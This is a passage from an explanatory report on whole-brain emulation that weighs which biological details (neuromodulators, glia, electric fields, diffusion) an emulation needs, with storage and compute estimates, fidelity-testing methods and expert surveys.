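The high estimate for undiscovered neuromodulators came partly from genetics. In 2003, some 150 to 200 human receptors had no known partner, and Sandberg and Bostrom expected the search for partners to reveal about 50 more transmitters. Most of the evidence since then concerns neuromodulators that were already known, so it strengthens the case for modelling neuromodulation but gives little reason to think that the undiscovered ones matter most. The 2008 table also listed adding them as a minor problem, which now looks optimistic. The detailed cortical model described earlier left out several effects of acetylcholine, one of the best-studied neuromodulators, because nobody had measured them in enough cell types.

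The estimate for diffusion has held up fairly well. Worm experiments suggest that some signals bypass synapses, which makes diffusion more likely to matter. But dopamine seems to act within a few micrometres of sparse release sites, so a model may need to simulate diffusion only over short distances.

How much detail an emulation needs in its body chemistry depends on how long it runs. Holding hormone levels constant would matter much more over several months than over a calm hour.

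The case for including glia has strengthened the most, because of the noradrenaline experiments in fish and mice. Electric fields still look like only a possible requirement, since nobody has cancelled them in a living animal to see what changes.

The estimates also don't specify what the emulation has to achieve. Elsewhere, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation with the full range of behaviour and learning typical of a species from one whose activity is closer to a particular brain's than to any other's. A standard daily pattern of cortisol might be enough for a species-typical emulation but not for an emulation of a particular brain.

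### Storage and computing power

Sandberg and Bostrom defined eleven levels of detail for an emulation. The table shows their rough requirements for a human brain at four of those levels.

| Level | What it adds | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Spikes and synaptic states | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations and neuromodulator states in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
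| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 10²⁶ |

A modeller can add one factor without moving the whole emulation to the next level of detail. An acetylcholine level and a receptor map would add little to the resources a spiking network needs, so these figures overstate what a single neuromodulator would require.

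If glia process information in fine detail, Sandberg and Bostrom expect storage to grow at least tenfold, although glia would need less frequent updates. If glia added nine times as many variables as the neurons and synapses have, but the program updated glia ten times a second and the rest a thousand times, glia would add only about 9% to the computation. The tenfold figure may be too high. It would make sense if glia outnumbered neurons ten to one, as many people once believed, but *Glial Signaling*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, cites about 100 billion of each.

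For electric fields, the 2008 estimate in the previous section was roughly 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion cubes, each 10 micrometres (µm) across. Each cube stores 12 numbers, with three for each of two vectors and six for the tissue's conductivity. At one byte per number, the total is about 17 terabytes, which is more than the original estimate but still only 0.2% of what the spiking network needs.

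The computing power is harder to estimate. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the field to need about as much as a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell, which would be at least 10²² operations per second. That seems too high for the field alone. A program that used 100 operations per cube and updated the field a thousand times a second would need 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, less than the spiking network. But the field depends on where current enters and leaves each neuron, and calculating that requires a detailed model. Most of the extra computing power would therefore go to modelling the neurons' shapes.

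Simulating diffusion could take more storage than simulating electric fields. Cubes 10 µm wide are too coarse for dopamine, which may travel only a few micrometres. Cubes 2 µm wide would be 125 times as numerous, and storing one byte per cube for each of 200 signalling molecules would take 35,000 terabytes. A modeller could avoid most of this storage by tracking each molecule only near the places that release it.

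Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits for a mammal-sized emulation are now memory and the speed of moving data between chips. By their estimate, one advanced graphics chip could do the calculations for a mouse brain made of simplified neurons. The model needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, but the chip has only 0.288 terabytes.

### Why measuring is harder than computing

A faster computer can't supply missing measurements. Sandberg and Bostrom called estimating parameters from brain images "the hardest and currently least understood issue". They describe a database of cortical neurons with 234 measurements of each cell's shape, 135 of its electrical behaviour and 51 of its genes. An electron microscope can capture the shape but misses most of the rest. It also can't always show whether a synapse works, because some silent synapses, which lack a common glutamate receptor, look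 the same as active ones.

Each neuromodulator may affect each cell type differently, so a brain region with 100 cell types and 200 neuromodulators would have 20,000 pairs to test, before anyone tried different doses or combinations. Once the measurements exist, a program can apply each effect with a few additions and multiplications. Genetic data could reduce the number of tests, since the activity of some ion-channel genes predicts a neuron's electrical properties.

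Modellers can also adjust unknown parameters until the model matches recordings, but several settings may match equally well. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study in which different combinations of ion channels produced the same activity in a model neuron. The successful combinations lay in narrow, separate regions of the parameter space, so most random choices would still have failed. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recordings of undisturbed activity often aren't enough to determine the parameters, and that researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons.

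### A rating scale and a plan for small animals

Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing brain models from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, two of which cover most of the factors that spiking networks omit.

| Score | Neuromodulation | Cell types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | One type of neuron |
| 1 | One neuromodulator, such as dopamine | Basic types, such as excitatory and inhibitory neurons |
| 2 | Several interacting neuromodulators | Some subclasses, such as different kinds of inhibitory neuron |
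| 3 | Interacting systems with feedback | Diverse types, possibly including cells other than neurons |

On this scale, the 2024 fly model would score 0 for neuromodulation and 1 for cell types. None of the models rated on it scored highly on every dimension.

The scale makes it easy to see what a model leaves out, but a model can score high without being accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate question. The scale also doesn't account for where neuromodulators act, so a model with three neuromodulators that affect every cell equally could outscore one with a careful receptor map for dopamine. It has no separate dimension for hormones or electric fields.

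The same report acknowledges that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and proposes a "detail-first" strategy to find out. Researchers would measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, then use models to work out which details matter. They could then apply the lessons to mammals, where nobody expects to record every neuron soon.

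This is a sensible plan, but researchers can't yet measure everything even in these animals. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, too short to capture many hormonal changes. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of known neuromodulatory signals.

Some results from small animals may not apply to people. Worms and flies have no myelin, and their brains lack the large sheets of parallel neurons that produce much of the human cortex's electric field. A human emulation might therefore need electric fields even if a fly emulation worked perfectly without them. Even the noradrenaline path through astrocytes ends in different receptors in fish and mice. Small animals are thus better for learning whether a kind of factor can matter than for finding the values to use in a human model.

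### Adding or removing one factor

To test whether an emulation needs a factor, modellers could build two versions, one in which the factor varies and one in which it stays constant. They would fit both versions to the same recordings, then check how well each predicts recordings they had kept back. Next, they could silence some of the animal's neurons or give it a drug, and check which version predicted the response. Finally, they could connect both versions to a simulated body and compare their behaviour with the animal's.

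In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) suggest that such tests compare neural activity by measuring firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and responses to stimuli. For human behaviour, they suggest standard tests of memory, planning and language, along with questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

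The choice of test matters because each factor affects different abilities. In mice, the effect of new myelin on memory appeared after a month, so a test of memory the next day would probably miss it. Linssen and Koene warn that time steps that are too long can make simulated neurons fire together artificially. Electric fields can also synchronise neurons, so anyone testing fields should shorten the steps until the results stop changing.

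Refitting can hide a missing factor. Suppose a neuromodulator lowers the threshold of the integrate-and-fire neuron from the first section, so that the neuron needs a rise of 6 mV instead of 7 mV to fire. A modeller who doesn't know about the neuromodulator leaves the threshold alone and increases every synaptic weight by a sixth. The table shows how many times each neuron fires per second.

| Neuromodulator | Synaptic drive in the real neuron | Real neuron | Refitted model |
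|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 10 mV | 49 | 49 |
| Present | 6.5 mV | 19 | 19 |
| Absent | 10 mV | 38 | 49 |
| Absent | 6.5 mV | 0 | 19 |

While the neuromodulator is present, the model matches the real neuron exactly, even for inputs the modeller didn't use for fitting. Increasing the weights and the rise required for a spike in the same proportion leaves the timing of every spike unchanged. The error appears only when the neuromodulator level changes. The recordings a modeller holds back for testing should therefore come from different states, such as sleep, hunger and stress, and not just from another part of the same session.

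The crustacean simulations described earlier have a similar limitation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) notes that very different settings produced similar rhythms, and suggests that a model doesn't need one exact set of values to perform the circuit's task. But Eve Marder, who helped run those simulations, told Carlsmith that the circuit's biology also helps it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most models can't reproduce. Settings that produce similar rhythms may therefore behave differently when the circuit changes modes.

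Removing one factor at a time can also miss factors that compensate for each other. If either of two neuromodulators can keep a circuit active, removing one may change nothing, even though removing both would stop it. Testing every combination of six factors would take 64 versions of the model. Linssen and Koene say that small effects can interact strongly, and that even a comprehensive set of tests couldn't prove an emulation faithful.

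Modellers could use simulated data to check whether their tests are sensitive enough. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested building one model in as much detail as possible and measuring how far simpler models could depart from it before noticeable differences appeared. For example, a modeller could generate recordings from a simulated network with astrocytes, fit a model without them, and see whether the tests detect the omission.

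### Slow waves and the brain's energy budget

AI Impacts argues that glia may increase the brain's signalling capacity by a small factor but are unlikely to change the nature of its signalling. One reason is that calcium waves moved through glia in the rat retina at about 14 to 23 µm per second, roughly a million times slower than a spike. The other is that neurons use most of the brain's energy, and if glia did far more computing than neurons, one would expect them to use at least a comparable amount. AI Impacts calls the energy argument mild evidence and acknowledges that researchers may yet find faster signals between glia.

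Glia could carry a lot of information even though their waves are slow, because many parts of an astrocyte might signal separately. If 10¹⁴ synapses each had an astrocyte process that sent one independent bit every ten seconds, the processes would together carry 10¹³ bits per second. 10¹¹ neurons that each fired once a second and sent two bits per spike would carry 2 × 10¹¹ bits per second. However, there is no good evidence that astrocyte processes are that independent.

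A signal can also matter without carrying much information or using much energy. For example, a slow signal from astroglia makes zebrafish stop swimming. So the arguments from speed and energy help estimate how large a computer an emulation needs, but they don't justify leaving glia out.

### What experts think

In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, participants generally favoured a level of detail somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome. Two thought a simpler model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes. The workshop was small, and Carlsmith warns that its participants were probably not representative of neuroscientists.

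Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. Several thought fairly simple neuron models would be enough. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador favoured something like integrate-and-fire neurons, while Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation, doubted that such simple models would do. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks, given the right software. He put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

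These figures concern doing what a brain can do, not copying a particular brain. A computer might plan and write as well as a person without representing that person's hormones. Carlsmith also says the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample and may have leaned towards lower estimates. Many told him that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, depend partly on gut feeling, training or a wish for their research to be important or tractable.

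Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed a larger group of 312 neuroscientists, some of them experts on engrams. Of these, 70.5% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of their synapses. The respondents had no clear consensus on which specific features or scales were critical.

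The majority view is encouraging for spiking-network emulation, because a spiking network can represent both connections and synaptic strengths. But the question was only about where the brain keeps long-term memories. Someone who holds the majority view could still think that astrocytes help to stabilise memories or that cortisol affects recall, so the answers don't show what else an emulation would need to form new memories or use old ones normally.
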